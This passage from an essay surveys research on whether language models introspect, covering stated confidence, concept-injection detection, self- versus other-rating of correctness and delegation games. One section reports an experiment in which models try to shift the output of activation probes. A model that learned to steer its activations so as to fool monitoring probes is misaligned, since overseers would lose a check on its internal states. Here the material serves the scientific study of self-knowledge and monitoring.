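If the models had privileged access to their own temperature, self-reflection should have been the most accurate method. It was no more accurate than prediction by other models, and accuracy didn't beat chance in any of the three conditions. The models therefore showed no knowledge of their own temperature, but the result can't show that an outsider does as well when a self-report is informative.

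Temperature is also an unusually hard test, because the network has no information about it apart from the text, whereas the activations do contain a confidence signal. The failure on temperature therefore doesn't settle whether stated confidence is introspection, though the three-way comparison is a good model for a test.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Some experiments have given more positive results. Binder and colleagues finetuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to Singh and colleagues, each model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did. Song and colleagues also count this as evidence of privileged access. But a model could succeed by simulating its response with much the same computation it would use to answer, which doesn't require a representation of its own states.

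Plunkett and colleagues finetuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models could then report these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about what people or models prefer. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have learned facts about themselves during training and recalled them later, instead of monitoring the decision as they made it. Similarly, a model could state low confidence about an old country word because it has learned that it is often wrong about such words.

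Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their activations. Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on some trials, and on those trials added a vector for a concept to the activations. The models detected a fair share of the injections and rarely reported one that hadn't happened. Someone who saw only the prompt couldn't have told the trials apart, so the experiment's design meets the requirement of privileged access.

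Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had, Gemma 3 27B largely did too, and Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. The researchers then added a condition that changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama and Qwen3 often called this an injection too. None of the models could reliably tell a change to the prompt from a change to the activations when given the options of either change or no change.

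Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. The models could still be monitoring their states, since a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations. Singh and colleagues recognise that a real monitor could register what a state contains without identifying its source. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether models can control their activations, which is harder than reporting them. The design copies experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without knowing how the researchers calculated it. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. One condition rewarded a high probe output, another rewarded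 a low one, and a third gave random scores.

Aoki and colleagues compared the high and low conditions in 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and outcome. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 of them, far more than chance would produce, but every effect was small. The results also varied a lot between models, with 19 of 30 tests significant for Qwen3-8B and 6 of 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

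More than half of the significant results (24 of 45) came from the sentiment dataset, which suggests another explanation. If the probe output drifts upwards, as it did in all three conditions, the scores rise when the researchers reward positive sentiment and fall when they reward negative sentiment. High scores are good news and low scores are bad news, so reading them could shift the sentiment in the activations without the model controlling its activations.

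### Whose answer the model rates

Stated confidence meets the causal part of Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, at least in Gemma, because the number changed when the activations after the answer were steered. It is less clear whether the number also describes an internal state accurately, because it isn't obvious which state it describes. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model an answer that it had "previously provided" and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. That question is about the answer, so a model can respond by considering the subject matter without considering itself.

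The experiments that traced Gemma's signal also put the answer in the prompt, and the signal arose as Gemma read it. This process doesn't require the answer to be Gemma's own, and Gemma's confidence also distinguished between more and less plausible answers written by GPT-4o. The signal may simply be an assessment of a question and answer, whoever wrote them.

Models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in the user's, but this seems to be an effect of the turn label. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open models rated all four options of multiple-choice questions in both positions, and their stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher in the model's turn. Among these models, the gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It was 11 points for GPT-5.2.

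The model would never have chosen most of these "own" answers, because every option took a turn in that position. The four ratings for a question should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. The extra confidence therefore came from a label in the text, not from any trace of having produced the answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) similarly reports that a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but that this bias largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size.

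### Self-rating against rating by another model

If a model has privileged access to whether its answers are right, it should predict which of them are right better than another equally capable model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this on MMLU in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They finetuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which answers were right, training each separately on its own record of right and wrong answers and on the other's. The input was either the question alone or the question with the full response. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "yes", not as a stated number. The table gives the AUROCs.

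| Predictor and target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's responses. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it also answered more of the questions correctly. To separate such differences in skill from an advantage in judging oneself, suppose that each AUROC is the sum of the predictor's skill, how predictable the target is, and a bonus $s$ when the two are the same model. Then

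$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\text{QQ} + \text{LL}) - (\text{QL} + \text{LQ})\bigr]$$

where QL is the AUROC when Qwen predicts Llama, and so on. The bonus is about 0.01 with the question only and −0.02 with the response, so there is little sign of a self-advantage.

Finetuning might have hidden an advantage the models already had, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without finetuning them. Their average AUROC was 0.685 when a model judged itself and 0.694 when it judged another. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, but it was worse at judging itself than at judging any of the others.

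A bonus near zero could also be the sum of two opposite effects. A small amount of private information could help a model rate its own answers, but its false beliefs could cancel out that advantage. A model that believes a falsehood will tend to give it as an answer and then rate it as correct, while a model that makes different mistakes may notice the error. This disadvantage of self-rating should matter less when the predictor sees only the question, and the bonus was slightly positive in that setting.

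Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for private information by asking 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, with a yes or no reply. If the replies reflect private information, then when one model says yes to a question and another says no, the first should be more likely to get it right. The rank correlation between these differences in confidence and differences in success was only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall.

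Mathematics seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that remained when accuracy was similar, but most of that correlation came from pairs in which only one model was specially trained in reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before replying. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they define metacognition as assessing one's abilities without using them.

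They also compared a model's own judgement, sampled 20 times, with the average judgement of all the models. The average predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, for example, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for its own judgement. This comparison favours the average, because averaging many judges cancels out their individual errors. A better test would add a model's own judgement to the average and check whether the prediction improves. The one-word replies also don't show how sure a model is, since one that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both say yes.

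These results differ somewhat from those of Kadavath and colleagues, who found that two similar models each gave slightly higher probabilities to the questions that only that model could answer. Together, the studies suggest that any private information a model has about its own correctness is small compared with what an outsider can work out.

### Correctness is not the internal state

Song and colleagues define privileged access as access to a system's internal states, but whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the system. An outsider could therefore predict a model's errors better than the model does and still know less about the model's internal signal.

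Suppose a model's internal confidence is 0.9 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for a right one, and it states 90% and 30%. A better-informed outsider assigns the same answers 20% and 80%. The outsider predicts correctness better, but the model has reported its internal confidence perfectly. Xiao and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against a model having privileged access to whether its answers are correct, but they are not evidence against it having privileged access to its internal confidence.

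The steering experiments provide some evidence that Gemma has access to the signal, because they changed its stated confidence without changing the question or answer. Someone reading only that text would have had no reason to change their estimate. In those runs, Gemma's number carried information about its activations that the text did not contain, much as Claude's reports did in Lindsey's experiment.

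In ordinary runs, however, a reader may be able to predict the signal from the text. Singh and colleagues found this problem in two other studies, where models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers predicted the labels about as well as the models did, using only the input words before any layer had processed them. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

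Gemma's signal does better against a simple baseline, because the wording and length of the question and answer barely predicted Gemma's verdicts on its own answers. But Gemma should be compared with an equally capable model that reads the same text and estimates Gemma's internal signal. If Gemma's stated confidence matched the signal more closely than the other model's estimate, Gemma would have privileged access to it under normal conditions. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

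Even this result wouldn't satisfy Singh and colleagues. If changing a representation changes behaviour, the representation has an effect, but the model may not represent it as a state of its own. Gemma's signal could be about the answer ("this looks right") and still determine the confidence Gemma states. Kumaran and colleagues call their account of Gemma second-order too, but they mean that a separate signal evaluates the answer, and that signal doesn't have to be about any of Gemma's own representations.

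### Drawing on one's own knowledge

Even if Gemma would rate another model's answer the same way, the rating would still depend on Gemma's own knowledge. A high rating for "form" as the name of a hare's nest reveals something about what Gemma has learned, whoever gave the answer.

Singh and colleagues attribute to Alex Byrne the view that people know their own beliefs by thinking about the subject of the belief rather than about their minds. To find out whether I believe it will rain, for example, I think about the weather. By that standard, stated confidence might count as self-knowledge, because a model that considers whether "form" is right and then states a number has expressed its own view of the matter.

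But this kind of self-knowledge can show only how plausible the model finds an answer now, not how the model arrived at it. A lucky guess and a firmly recalled answer would get the same rating if the model found both equally plausible on rereading. To know whether the model was guessing, users would need a report that depends on how it produced the answer. Prompts that paste in a finished answer are poorly suited to testing whether a model can give such a report.

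### Tests without a self-report

Researchers can also test whether models act on their confidence, as in the abstention study. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes the Delegate Game, in which a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. The prompt includes earlier questions and feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can estimate the teammate's ability. The researchers ask the model all the questions beforehand to find out which it can answer alone.

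Eight of 11 models chose well enough to score higher than they had alone on GPQA's science questions, but only two did so on SimpleQA's factual questions. GPQA is multiple choice, unlike SimpleQA. When the researchers swapped the formats, more models succeeded on the factual questions and fewer on the science questions, so the format explains much of the difference.

The score also depends on how willing a model is to delegate, so the researchers calculated the correlation between its choice to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly beforehand. The highest value was 0.32. A model that knew the answers to half the questions would reach this value by answering 66% of those it knew and delegating 66% of those it didn't. Larger and newer models tended to do better, though GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o.

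The game avoids the problem that models have learned to produce plausible statements about themselves, but it doesn't show that they have privileged access to what they know, because a model could simply delegate the questions that look hard. The researchers controlled for some cues, such as question length, and the link between what a model delegated and what it knew remained significant on all four sets of questions for five models. They didn't run the stricter test of having a different model decide which questions to delegate.

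A related experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats an earlier question, says the model's answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without showing the original. Several recent models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said the first reply had been lost. Some may have done so by choosing more randomly. In Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, the answer probabilities were more spread out than before, which fits that explanation, but in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 they were less spread out.

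### Useful confidence and other self-reports

Users mostly want to know whether an answer is right, and for that purpose a confidence report doesn't need to be introspective. A different model may give a better one. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and compared it with versions trained on one model's record each. The combined version predicted correctness better for every model, raising AUROC by an average of 0.041. In Moran and Whiting's study, a simple regression on counts of features such as hedging words in a model's reasoning beat the model's own yes-or-no judgement on three of six benchmarks.

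Introspection would matter more where outsiders can't judge the answer or can't tell from the text what went wrong. Song and colleagues value it because it could provide information about a model without an external evaluator. If stated confidence is only a capable reader's assessment of the answer, it can't provide that information, and a stronger reader would be the better choice.

Accurate stated confidence is also no evidence that a model's reports about its motives or feelings are accurate. Researchers can check confidence against right and wrong answers, and developers can train models on the results. They have no comparable answer key for whether a model wanted to please the user or felt uneasy about a request. A model can also judge an answer by thinking about its subject, but that won't reveal why the model answered as it did.

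Human writing is full of explanations of motives and feelings, which a model can imitate as easily as Gemini imitated a poet reading aloud. These explanations may be unreliable even when people give them, since Singh and colleagues note from psychology research that people often invent reasons for their behaviour. To show that a model's report of a motive depends on that motive, researchers would have to identify the relevant state in the model and change it, as they did for confidence in Gemma.
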